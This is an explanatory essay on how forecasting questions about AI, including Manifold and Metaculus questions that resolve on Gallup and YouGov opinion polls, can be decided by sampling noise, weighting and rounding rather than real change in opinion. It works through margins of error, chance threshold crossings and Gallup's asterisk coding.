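# Forecasting Questions About AI That Resolve on Real Change Instead of Sampling Noise

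## How a forecasting question resolves, and how noise can decide it

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability and somebody later settles. Metaculus, where forecasters compete for accuracy, and Manifold, where they trade with play money, both carry many questions about AI. Most people learn about public attitudes to AI, the abilities of AI models and the harm those models do through published numbers. So a question writer tends to pick one of those numbers, a value it has to reach and a date, and anyone can then check the answer. But a published number can move for several reasons, and only some of them have to do with what the question writer wanted to know.

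Two Manifold questions show how small a change can be enough to decide how a question resolves. Every year since 2023 the polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, has asked American adults whether AI does more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of both. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?* started from the 2024 result, when 13% chose "more good", and would resolve YES if the 2025 figure was 14% or higher. Traders at one point put the chance at 20%. The 2025 figure was 12%, which under the written rule means NO. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* used that 12% as its new starting point, and traders at one point put the chance at 33%. The 2026 figure was 9%, which also means NO.

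The 2026 question contains an error. It resolves YES if the "more good" share is higher "than in 2024, i.e. 13% or higher", but the 2024 share was itself 13%. The next sentence, under which "the same (12%)" means NO, makes sense only if the comparison is with 2025. Presumably the author reused the previous year's text and updated the figures but not the year. The share came in at 9%, so the error didn't affect the outcome. At exactly 13%, Manifold, which had reserved the decision for itself, would have had to choose between the comparison with 2024, which gives NO, and the 13% threshold, which gives YES.

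### Which of Gallup's moves were real

The 2025 question depended on a difference of one percentage point, or about thirty people in Gallup's 2025 sample. A different sample from the same week would have given slightly different shares. Pollsters express this variation as a margin of error, a range either side of the result that should contain the true share in about 95 samples out of 100. The margin is narrower for answers that few people give than for those that about half give.

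| Year | Adults interviewed | More good than harm | More harm than good | Margin near 10% | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5,835 | 13% | 31% | ±1.3 points | ±2.1 points |
| 2025 | 3,007 | 12% | 31% | ±1.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| 2026 | 3,270 | 9% | 39% | about ±1.6 points | about ±2.7 points |

The 2024 sample size and margins come from Bentley University and Gallup's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from their *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2025 Report* (2025). The 2026 sample size comes from Gallup (2026), but the 2026 margins are inferred by assuming that Gallup's weighting reduced precision as much as it did in 2025.

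A change between two years has a wider margin of error than either year alone, because both results have sampling error. For the "more good" share, the margin is a little over two points. The fall from 13% to 12% is therefore indistinguishable from no change. A rise to 14% would have been too, even though it would have resolved the question YES. The fall from 12% to 9% is just outside the margin, but Gallup publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded drop could be anywhere from two to four points. That drop is probably real. The four-point drop over two years, from 13% to 9%, is more likely to be real.

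The "more harm" share in Gallup's poll rose eight points between 2025 and 2026. The margin of error on that change was just under four points, and sampling noise almost never produces a change that large. A separate telephone poll by Quinnipiac University also found a rise. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, in a poll of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Because Quinnipiac polled its own sample, an accident of Gallup's sample cannot explain the rise Quinnipiac found.

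American opinion of AI shifted a good deal, but Manifold's pair of questions tracked the answer where the shift was smallest and hardest to see.

Gallup's own writers seem to have read their figures this way. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) called the 2025 share "a steady 12%", while Manifold's 2026 question describes the same result as a decline. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the rise in "more harm" first and described the "more good" share as having "fallen slightly". An annual poll gives readers few data points for judging whether a change is real. According to the launch notice for *Americans on AI*, a survey that NORC at the University of Chicago runs every two weeks, most polling on AI is one-off, which makes it hard to tell stable attitudes from noise.

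### The parts of a question, and how forecasters score

Manifold's two questions are *binary*, meaning the answer is YES or NO. In a *numeric* question, forecasters predict the value itself, such as the percentage Gallup will report. In a *range* question, they divide their probability among bands, such as 8–10% and 11–13%. The *baseline* is the last published value when the author writes the question, which was 13% for the first Manifold question and 12% for the second. The *threshold* is the value the measure must reach for a YES, which was 14% for the first and 13% for the second. A range question has a threshold at the edge of every band, so when the bands are narrow, noise can push the result across any of several thresholds.

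*Resolution* is the decision on what a question's answer turned out to be. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules that name the source and the result that settle the question, and the *resolver* is the person, body or program that applies them. If nobody can apply the criteria fairly, for example because the source has stopped publishing, the resolver may cancel the question without an answer, which is called *annulment*.

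A Manifold range question from AI Digest's 2026 forecasting survey has most of these parts. Forecasters predict the net score in a YouGov poll on AI's effects on society, which is the share of respondents who think the benefits of AI "greatly" or "somewhat" outweigh the drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite. The criteria allow two wordings of YouGov's question, plus any other the resolver finds comparable, and give Eli Lifland the final say. If YouGov runs no comparable poll in the last six months of 2026, the question resolves as "ambiguous". These criteria are carefully drafted to handle a missing poll or a reworded question, but they don't address a poll that runs as expected and produces a score one point over the edge of a range.

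Interview dates matter too. Gallup conducted its 2025 interviews between May 5 and May 12 and, according to Manifold, published the results in September. The figure for 2025 therefore measured opinion in only one week of May, and anyone trading that summer was betting on a result that news about AI could no longer change.

Once a question resolves, forecasters get a score. A common rule is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier: write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO), and square the result. Lower is better, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. For a forecast of 20%:

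- if the question resolves NO, the score is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
- if the question resolves YES, the score is (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

The forecaster receives the same 0.64 penalty whether Americans warmed to AI or Gallup happened to reach a few dozen more enthusiasts. Good forecasters allow for this, so the probabilities they publish already reflect sampling noise.

### Real change, sampling noise and a changed measure

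A measure can pass its threshold because the world changed, or because the pollster changed the wording, the answer options or the way of reaching people. It can also pass because of sampling noise when the population has changed little or not at all, which is called a *chance crossing*.

Two polls from the spring of 2025 show how much the choice of measure alone can change a result. In April, Quinnipiac University (2025) reported that 38% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day life. In May, Gallup's "more good" share was 12%. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in a month. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about AI in general, and Gallup's respondents could choose "equal amounts", as 57% of them did. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found the same tendency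 to choose a middle answer. In a Pew Research Center poll, 37% chose it and 9% chose the positive answer. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the size of each share varied with the wording.

If Gallup had dropped its middle answer option in 2026, the "more good" share would very likely have risen above 13%. Manifold's question would then have resolved YES even though opinion of AI worsened that year.

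All this matters to somebody who meets a forecast as news. "A 33% chance that American opinion of AI will improve" sounds like a statement about Americans. But some of that 33% may be the chance of a lucky sample. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that opinion will stay put and a 10% chance that it will improve. Suppose also that the poll passes the threshold 30% of the time when opinion stays put and 80% of the time when it improves. (These figures are invented, though not wild for a threshold one point above the baseline.) The right forecast for YES is then

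0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35

More than three-quarters of that 35% comes from noise. If the question resolves YES, the chance that opinion improved is 0.08 / 0.35, or about 23%, so a headline that Americans are warming to AI would probably be wrong. The forecaster is right to answer 35% to the question as written, but the reader is misled about whether opinion improved.

By contrast, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the 2026 results as a turn against AI, based on the rise from 31% to 39%. A sample of three thousand is large enough to support that claim.

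### What the published guides advise

The existing advice to question writers is mostly about clarity. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for tight criteria that leave the resolver little discretion, defined terms, a regularly published numerical source, a ruling on edge cases, and a fallback in case the source disappears. They also recommend the Clairvoyance Test, credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which requires that a clairvoyant who could see the future be able to say definitely whether the criteria came true. Their advice to proofread for consistency would have caught the slip over 2024. Their advice to specify units might have caught another error, since Manifold called the rise from 10% to 13% "an improvement of 3%" when it is an increase of three percentage points, or 30%.

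Apart from that slip, the Gallup questions do well by these standards. The source is reputable and public, and the resolver can look up the answer in a minute. A clairvoyant could read next year's figure off Gallup's website. But that test establishes only that the question will have a definite answer, which it will even if the figure changes only because of sampling noise. Rules for edge cases don't help much either. They can settle how the question resolves if the published figure is exactly 13%, but they can't make the difference between 12% and 13% meaningful.

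Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, which moderators use to vet submissions, comes closer. It tells them to consider whether the author wants to forecast a particular source or the "true answer", and Metaculus assumes the latter unless the author stresses otherwise. This distinction is right for a poll, since the true answer is the share among all American adults and Gallup's figure is an estimate of it. However, the checklist's remedy is to list fallback sources, which helps when a source disappears but much less when it publishes on time and its figure is off by a point. The rule that a headline should not make a stronger claim than the criteria do is more useful here. "Will American opinion of AI improve?" is a much stronger claim than "Will Gallup's rounded figure be at least one point higher?", and a moderator who applied the rule strictly would have sent the question back. Even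 so, neither document mentions margins of error.

The other guide, *Best practices for question writing*, came out of a 2019 project to write questions about AI progress. It lists six ways a question can fail to capture the uncertainty its author had in mind. Two involve unclear text. *Ambiguity* comes from terms like "AGI", and *underspecification* from criteria that leave out a possible case. Another is that a question can reward dishonest answers. For example, if a question asks whether the world will end by some date, no one can be rewarded for correctly answering YES.

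The remaining three relate to noise. *Spurious resolutions* satisfy the criteria as written but miss their intention. The guide's example is a question about loss of life in the contested South China Sea, which would resolve YES if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. A poll result that crosses a question's threshold by chance also fits this description. An author can exclude accidents at sea by adding a clause, but every poll result contains sampling noise, even when the question resolves correctly. *Trivial pathways* are causes unrelated to the subject that decide the answer. The guide's example is a question about when AI will play the game Angry Birds at a superhuman level, which depends mostly on whether anybody bothers to try. Sampling noise is also such a cause, though the guide does not list it.

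*Failed parameter tuning* means setting a threshold where the answer is hardly in doubt. To avoid it, the guide advises authors to choose the value that leaves forecasters most uncertain. But when a poll has been steady and nobody expects much change, that value is right beside the baseline, where noise has the most influence. The one-point bar of 2025 is a natural result of this advice. Manifold's *Will Americans believe AI does more good than harm in 2025?* went to the other extreme with the same Gallup data. It would resolve YES only if the "more good" share, which started at 13%, overtook the "more harm" share, which started at 31%. Sampling noise could not have closed that 18-point gap, but there was very little left to forecast.

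## Sampling theory: how often a poll crosses a threshold when nothing has changed

How much a poll's result varies from one sample to the next depends on how many people the pollster interviews, how common the answer is and how heavily the pollster weights the sample. A question writer can use these to work out the probability that a poll will cross the question's threshold even if nobody has changed their mind.

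### The margin around one result

Suppose a share p of all adults holds some opinion about AI, and a pollster interviews n of them at random. Write 1 for each person who holds the opinion and 0 for each person who doesn't. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), which is largest when the public splits evenly and shrinks as the opinion becomes rare. The poll's result is the average of n such answers, and averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone, is the square root of that:

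σ = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 interviews and an even split, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points either side. *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls* (Franklin, 2002) gives the shortcut 1/√n, which comes to 5 points for 400 interviews, 4 for 625 and 3 for 1,111. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many interviews.

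The margin of error printed with a poll is normally the one for a 50% share. With 625 interviews, Franklin puts that margin at 4 points, compared with about 3 points for a 20% share.

Real polls are less precise than these formulas suggest, mainly because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. The *design effect* is the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 interviews are as precise as a simple random sample of 1,000 / 1.5 = 667, which is the *effective sample size*. The standard error for an even split rises to 1.94 points and the margin to 3.8. A design effect of 1.5 may even be a little low. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of American attitudes to AI, had a design effect of 1.68, so its 1,330 interviews gave a margin of 3.5 points instead of 2.7.

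### The margin around a change

A change between two polls, like those in Gallup's yearly results, carries the sampling error of both. If the pollster drew the samples independently, the variances add. When both polls have the same standard error σ, the standard error of the change is

√(σ² + σ²) = √2 · σ ≈ 1.41σ

For two polls of 1,000 with a design effect of 1.5, the standard error of the change is 2.74 points, and the margin around the change is 5.4 points. Franklin gives the example of two Associated Press/Ipsos polls from early 2007, each of about 1,000 adults, in which approval of President George W. Bush fell from 36% to 32%. The fall was just inside the 4.15-point margin for the change, though a reader who compared it with each poll's own margin of 3.1 points might have thought it was real.

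The same arithmetic applies to polls on AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports the second wave of the center's AI questions, based on 1,320 interviews in June and July. If the two waves surveyed different people and used similar weighting, an answer near 50% had to move about five points between spring and summer to exceed the margin of error for the change.

### How often an unchanged public crosses a threshold

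Let μ be the true share, which stays the same. The baseline is μ plus a sampling error e₁, and the next poll's result is μ plus another sampling error e₂. A question with a threshold d points above the baseline resolves YES if

μ + e₂ ≥ μ + e₁ + d, which is the same as e₂ − e₁ ≥ d

The true share drops out, so the answer depends only on the two errors. Their difference follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard error of √2 · σ. The probability of a chance crossing is therefore

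1 − Φ( d / (√2 · σ) )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a threshold three points up, d / (√2 · σ) is 3 / 2.74 = 1.10, and about 14% of the curve lies above that. The table gives the results for two polls of 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5.

| Threshold above the baseline | Chance crossing, share near 50% | Chance crossing, share near 10% |
|---|---|---|
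| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 36% | 27% |
| 2 points | 23% | 11% |
| 3 points | 14% | 3% |
| 4 points | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 points | 3% | 0.1% |

The hypothetical 30% in the earlier example of a one-point threshold falls between the 36% and the 27% here. When the threshold equals the baseline, the chance of crossing it is 50%, whatever the sample size. All the figures assume unrounded results. If a pollster publishes whole percentages, the threshold is effectively about half a point closer, so the chances are higher.

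They also assume a single poll at the end. Many questions ask whether a measure will reach some level *by* a date, so every poll before that date is another chance for noise to push the result past that level. If a pollster runs six such polls while opinion stays near 50%, the chance that at least one comes in three points above the baseline is about 40%, compared with 14% for a single poll.

### How often a poll misses a real change

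Raising the threshold keeps noise out, but it also shuts out real changes. If the true share rises by Δ points, the next poll falls short of the threshold with probability

Φ( (d − Δ) / (√2 · σ) )

For the same two polls and a share near 50%, the chances of missing a real rise are:

| Threshold above the baseline | Real rise of 3 points | Real rise of 5 points | Real rise of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
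| 1 point | 23% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 3 points | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| 5 points | 77% | 50% | 14% |

A threshold set at exactly the change a question's author cares about misses a real change of that size half the time. A five-point threshold, for example, excludes nearly all chance crossings but also half of real five-point shifts.

Statisticians combine the two errors into a *smallest detectable change*. By convention, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors of the change, here 5.4 points, and polls of an unchanged public cross it 2.5% of the time in a given direction. For polls to cross it 80% of the time, the true share has to move another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 7.7 points. For a share near 10%, the total is 4.6 points. Opinion seldom moves by 7.7 points in a year, so two polls of a thousand people are poorly suited to most yearly questions about a common view. Detecting a three-point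 change as reliably would take about 6,500 interviews in each poll.

### Net scores, and YouGov's question on AI's benefits

A net score is noisier than either of the two shares behind it. If a sample includes too many enthusiasts, it probably also includes too few sceptics, and the two errors add up when one share is subtracted from the other. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a rule of thumb for election polls. A margin of error of 3 points on one candidate's share becomes about 6 points on the lead, and about 8 on the change in the lead between two polls. In Pew's hypothetical example, a candidate's 3-point gain on a rival between polls is consistent with anything from a 5-point loss to an 11-point gain.

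Doubling is only right when nearly everybody picks one side or the other. For the exact figure, give each respondent +1 for the positive answer, −1 for the negative answer and 0 for anything else. The average of these scores is the net score, p₁ − p₂. The average of their squares is p₁ + p₂, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the variance of the net score is

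( p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)² ) / n

Franklin, who takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, shows that it can change whether a lead falls outside the margin of error. In a 2007 poll of 735 Republican primary voters in North Carolina, Rudy Giuliani led Newt Gingrich by 31% to 25%. Doubling the poll's margin gives 7.2 points, which makes the 6-point lead look like noise, but the formula gives a margin of 5.4 points, which the lead exceeds.

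The YouGov range question in AI Digest's 2026 survey depends on a net score of this kind. The matching Manifold market, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, divides results into ranges ten points wide and lists the last result as −11. Each range includes its lower edge, so −10 falls in the range from −10 to 0, and −11 falls in the one below it.

The −11 comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of August 14–16, 2025, in which 1,126 people answered the question. There, 8% thought that the benefits of AI for society "greatly" outweigh the drawbacks and 17% that they "somewhat" do, which makes 25%. On the other side were 20% and 16%, which makes 36%. The working goes as follows:

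- The variance of one person's score is 0.25 + 0.36 − (0.25 − 0.36)² = 0.598. Dividing by 1,126 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.3 points.
- YouGov reports that its weights have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.851. A common approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of that deviation, or 1.72. The standard error rises to 3.0 points and the margin to 5.9.
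- The next poll has an error of its own. If it is about the same size, the standard error of the change is 1.41 × 3.0, or 4.3 points.
- The edge of the next range is one point away. Since 1 / 4.3 = 0.23, the next poll reaches −10 or better about 41% of the time, and it almost never gets as far as 0.

So when public opinion hasn't changed, the poll result lands in the next range four times in ten. The table lists all the probabilities beside Manifold's odds at one point.

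| Range for the net score | If opinion does not change | Manifold's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Below −30 | under 0.1% | 11% |
| −30 to −20 | 2% | 23% |
| −20 to −10 | 57% | 27% |
| −10 to 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 0 or above | 0.5% | 15% |

Manifold's odds are much more spread out, and they should be, since opinion could move in a year and Eli Lifland, who has the final say, may accept more than one wording. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society on a scale from "entirely positive" to "entirely negative", and 16% chose the positive side against 47% for the negative. The net score of −31 would fall in the lowest range if Lifland judged the wording comparable. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) put one of the accepted wordings to Americans again on November 5, 2026, so the "ambiguous" clause is unlikely to matter, though the question could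 be hard to settle even with a poll available.

Much of the problem is that −11 is near the edge of its range. Had the last result been −15, in the middle, a new poll would have landed in the same range about three times in four if opinion hadn't changed. It would still have landed in a neighbouring range the other quarter of the time, because ten points is narrow for a measure whose change has a standard error of 4.3. Reducing that to one in ten would take ranges about 14 points wide, with the baseline in the middle.

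### Questions written after a surprising poll

The chance-crossing formula describes questions in general, whether their baseline was a little high or a little low. It goes wrong when something about the baseline prompted someone to write the question. People write questions about news, and polls make news when their results are surprising. According to Pew Research Center, HuffPost Pollster listed 590 national polls on the Obama–Romney race in 2012, and about 30 of them should have missed the truth by more than their margin of error through sampling alone. Pew adds that such outliers tend to get a great deal of attention.

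A surprising poll result usually reflects both real change and sampling error. The next poll is unlikely to have the same error, so its result tends to be closer to the usual level. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens even if opinion doesn't change.

Polls using YouGov's other accepted wording, which asks whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative, provide an example. The three below come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and *AI* (2026). The 2025 poll is earlier than the one that produced the −11, which has the same title.

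| Interviews | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 8–11, 2025 | 32% | 45% | −13 |
| January 8–10, 2026 | 26% | 49% | −23 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 31% | 46% | −15 |

The ten-point fall to January is just outside the 9.4-point margin of error for a change, and the eight-point recovery by April is inside it. The three polls are consistent with opinion worsening over the winter and then recovering, but also with a smaller real dip exaggerated by sampling error in January.

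Now suppose somebody had written a question in late January with −23 as the baseline. To work out what to expect, a forecaster needs a view of how much true opinion moves around. Suppose the usual level is −13 and the true net score typically strays about 3 points from it (an assumption, since three polls can't establish it). The January poll has a standard error of 3.3 points. The best guess for true opinion in January lies between the usual level and the reading, and the share of the distance to allow is

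3² / (3² + 3.3²) = 0.45

Less than half of the ten-point drop is likely to be real, so the best guess for the true value is −17.5. The next poll should be near −17.5, even if opinion of AI hasn't improved.

A question asking whether the net score would improve by three points from the latest figure, to −20 or better, would then resolve YES about 73% of the time even if public opinion had not changed. The chance-crossing formula, which does not account for the usual level, gives 26%. A question asking whether the score would fall a further three points would resolve YES about 2% of the time.

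The simplest protection is to use an older baseline or an average. The August and January results average −18, which is almost the same as the best guess above and only three points from the April result.

### Averaging polls and interviewing the same people again

Averaging k independent polls divides the variance by k, provided that opinion does not change during the polling. Annenberg's spring survey consisted of two half-samples, one of 659 people with a margin of error of 5.0 points and one of 671 with a margin of 4.9. Together they have a margin of 3.5 points, as dividing by √2 predicts.

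How much this helps depends on what the question's author averages. The table uses polls of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.5, a share near 50%, and a threshold three points above the baseline.

| Baseline | Result | Chance crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One poll | One poll | 14% |
| Average of four polls | One poll | 8% |
| Average of two polls | Average of two polls | 6% |
| Average of four polls | Average of four polls | 1.4% |
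| One poll | The same people, one in five of whom switch | 4% |

Averaging only the baseline is easy, since those polls already exist, but its benefit is limited. Even a perfectly known baseline would leave a 6% chance of crossing the threshold when nothing has changed, because the final poll still has its own sampling error. Averaging the polls that resolve the question as well reduces that chance much more, but a real change halfway through the period then shows up at half its size. This hardly matters for a question about opinion over a whole year, but it can ruin the measure for a question about the effect of a particular event. Pew similarly notes that a run of polls moving the same way is good evidence of a trend, even if no two consecutive polls differ by more than the margin of error.

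The last row of the table is for a pollster who interviews the same people twice. Franklin's formula for two polls doesn't apply there because it assumes independent samples. People who give the same answer both times add nothing to the change, so the only noise comes from those who switch. If each person is scored +1 for switching to the answer, −1 for switching away and 0 for staying put, the variance of the change has the same form as the variance of a net score. If 10% switch each way, the standard error of the change is 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for independent samples. It is smaller still when fewer people switch.

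Interviewing the same people again does little to improve the estimate of the level of opinion, because if the first sample had too many enthusiasts, the second will have nearly as many. If one person in five changes their answer between waves, averaging the two waves cuts the standard error of the level by only 11%, compared with 29% for two independent samples. Repeat interviews suit a question about whether opinion rose, but they help less with one that has a fixed threshold, such as whether a majority will think that AI does more harm than good.

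## Weighting, rare answers and rounding: Gallup's "most important problem" question

Most of the examples so far assumed a design effect of 1.5. In a real poll, the design effect depends on how much the respondents differ from the population, and readers can usually estimate it from what the pollster publishes. Sampling error is largest relative to a share when the share is very small. For example, Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. Fewer than 1% name technology, and forecasters have written several questions about that share.

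### Why weighting makes a poll noisier

Gallup weights its poll responses because some people are easier to reach than others. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,200 American adults from July 2026, in which 704 respondents were 55 or older and 205 were aged 18 to 34. After weighting, the older group counts as 484 people and the younger group as 311, so on average each older respondent counts as about 0.7 people and each younger one as about 1.5.

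The weights correct the balance of ages, but they also make some accidents of sampling count for more. If a respondent under 35 happens to hold an unusual view, it enters the result one and a half times. With a weight w for each person, the variance of the result is

p(1 − p) × Σw² / (Σw)²

When all weights are equal, this reduces to p(1 − p) / n, the formula for a simple random sample. The ratio between the two is the design effect:

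n × Σw² / (Σw)² = 1 + cv²

Here cv is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. This is Leslie Kish's approximation, which gave 1.72 for YouGov's poll on the benefits of AI. For Gallup's three age groups the working looks like this:

| Age | Interviews | Weighted count | Weight per person | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 205 | 311 | 1.52 | 472 |
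| 35–54 | 260 | 379 | 1.46 | 552 |
| 55 and over | 704 | 484 | 0.69 | 333 |
| All who gave an age | 1,169 | 1,174 | | 1,357 |

The design effect from age is 1,169 × 1,357 / 1,174² = 1.15. The same calculation gives 1.08 for education and 1.14 for race. If the three adjustments were independent, their effects would multiply to about 1.4. Gallup also weights by region, party, phone use and more.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. If older and younger people answer very differently, weighting by age removes some sampling error as well as adding some, so the true design effect for that question is smaller than the formula gives.

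### Reading the design effect off a published margin

Gallup states a margin of ±4 points for the July poll, including the design effect. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of ±2.83. Margins grow with the square root of the design effect, so the design effect is (4 / 2.83)², or about 2, and the effective sample size is about 600. But Gallup rounds its margins, so the unrounded margin could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5, which puts the design effect between about 1.5 and 2.5.

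A second poll, Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), narrows this down. It put some questions to only half its sample, about 500 people, with a margin of ±5. The margin before rounding was less than 5.5, so the design effect in June was below 1.6. If the design effect was the same in July, it was between 1.5 and 1.6. It may well vary from month to month, so the calculations below use either 1.5 or the range from 1.5 to 2.

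Other surveys lose more precision to weighting. The 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey had a margin of error of ±2.8 points on 3,007 interviews, which implies a design effect of about 2.5. It was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200.

### The "public attention" question

People answer Gallup's question in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories, one of which is "Advancement of computers/technology". People can name more than one problem, so the percentages for July 2026 add up to 133.

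The 2025 edition of AI Digest's forecasting survey used this category to measure public attention to AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took the survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, though every question was optional. It asked what percentage of Americans would name technology as the top problem by the end of 2025. The background note gave recent results as around or below 0.5%. The median forecast was 2%, roughly where education and crime stood in April 2025. On Metaculus, six forecasters answered the same question, with a median of 1.44%.

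Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement...*, the market that matches the survey question, resolves to the average of Gallup's four latest monthly results, although "By December 31st 2025" sounds as if one good month would be enough. Averaging is a good idea for such a small share because it halves the noise.

The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the survey's results with AI Digest, gives a baseline of 0.38% for September to December 2024 and a final answer of 0.625%. It concludes that forecasters somewhat overestimated public concern about AI. A few forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and worries about AI safety to catch the public's attention.

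That conclusion holds up. If 2% of Americans had really been naming technology, the four-month average would have had a margin of error of about 0.6 points, for a range of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. The observed average of 0.625% is far below that.

Whether the share rose at all during 2025 is much less clear. Suppose the true share was 0.5% throughout and Gallup interviewed 1,000 people a month:

- Over four months, the standard error of the average is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 4,000), or 0.11 points.
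- A design effect between 1.5 and 2 raises that to between 0.14 and 0.16 points.
- The change between two such averages has a standard error of 0.19 to 0.22 points and a margin of about 0.4.

The rise was 0.25 points, well inside the margin of error. If public opinion had not changed, a rise at least that large would still occur 10% to 13% of the time.

### What an asterisk is worth

Even this overstates how informative the 0.25 is, because Gallup doesn't publish shares this small. It rounds to whole percentages. It prints an asterisk for anything above zero but below 0.5%, and a dash when nobody gave the answer. In the July 2026 poll, an asterisk meant fewer than six of the 1,200 weighted respondents.

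Someone therefore had to assign a number to the asterisk, and the published results indicate which one. Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026) lists an asterisk for October and November 2025 and 1% for December. The four readings from September to December average 0.625, so they add up to 2.5. If an asterisk counts as 0.5, October to December add up to 2.0, and September must also have been an asterisk. The only other solution is that an asterisk counts as 0.25 and September was 1%.

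Epoch AI's baseline all but rules out that alternative. It averages 0.45% over the ten months from March to December 2024, so the monthly values add up to 4.5, which is exactly nine asterisks at 0.5 and one dash at zero. If each asterisk counted as 0.25, several months would have to be at 1% or higher, which doesn't fit a background note that put recent results around or below 0.5%. The 0.38% average for September to December 2024 is then three asterisks and a dash, which average 0.375%.

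The entire rise from 0.375 to 0.625 comes from one month with a printed 1 replacing a month with a dash. In a poll of 1,000, about five people are enough to produce a printed 1.

An asterisk means less than 0.5%, so counting it as 0.5% always overstates the share. Gallup also published the weighted counts behind its July 2026 percentages. Three of the 1,200 respondents named technology, or 0.25%, so counting the asterisk as 0.5% would double the share.

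If AI Digest had counted each asterisk as 0.25, the 2025 answer would have been 1.75 / 4, or about 0.44%. That would have put it in Manifold's 0.21–0.5% range instead of its 0.51–1% range and changed which forecasters were right. The unrounded average of Gallup's four results could have been anywhere from 0.13% to 0.75%, which covers parts of three Manifold ranges. The unrounded baseline was between 0 and 0.375%. Because of rounding alone, the change from the baseline could have been anywhere from a fall of 0.25 percentage points to a rise of 0.75.

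Because of weighting, the result also depends on who the five people are. With the age weights alone, five mentions from people under 35 in the July poll would have counted as 7.6 mentions and appeared as 1%, while five from people over 55 would have counted as 3.4 and appeared as an asterisk.

The table shows how often a poll of 1,000 people would report 1% or more. The calculations treat the poll as a simple random sample of 667 people, its effective sample size at a design effect of 1.5.

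| True share | Chance that Gallup prints 1% or more |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 14% |
| 0.4% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 43% |
| 0.75% | 73% |
| 1% | 90% |

Combined with the coding rule, this can make the wrong range the most likely resolution even when nothing has changed and everyone follows the rules. For example, a steady true share of 0.4% belongs in Manifold's 0.21–0.5% range. Four asterisks average exactly 0.5, so a single printed 1 pushes the average into the next range unless a dash cancels it. The average ends up above 0.5 about 70% of the time.

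Manifold had a simpler market on the same data, on whether 1% of Americans would name technology before the end of 2025. In mid-December 2025 the market put the chance at 22%. That is roughly the chance that one more poll would give a rounded figure of 1% if the true share stayed at 0.35%. Gallup finished that month's interviews on December 15 and reported 1%.

### The readings since

Gallup's trend table does not yet show whether attention to AI is rising. The readings from October 2025 to September 2026 come from the April 2026 release and Gallup's running record of the series, *Most Important Problem*.

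| Month | Named technology | Month | Named technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | * | April 2026 | 1% |
| November 2025 | * | May 2026 | * |
| December 2025 | 1% | June 2026 | * |
| January 2026 | * | July 2026 | * |
| February 2026 | * | August 2026 | 1% |
| March 2026 | * | September 2026 | 1% |

Four of the twelve readings are 1%. A constant true share slightly above 0.4% would produce four on average, so the year alone shows no sign of a trend, and the two consecutive 1% readings at the end are little evidence of one.

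If the decoding above is right, none of the ten readings from March to December 2024 was 1%. If the chance of a printed 1% had been the same in both periods, all four 1% readings would have fallen in the later twelve months about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real rise, perhaps from around 0.2% to around 0.4%. Even this evidence took 22 polls, and the four-month averages that resolved the survey question could not have shown the rise.

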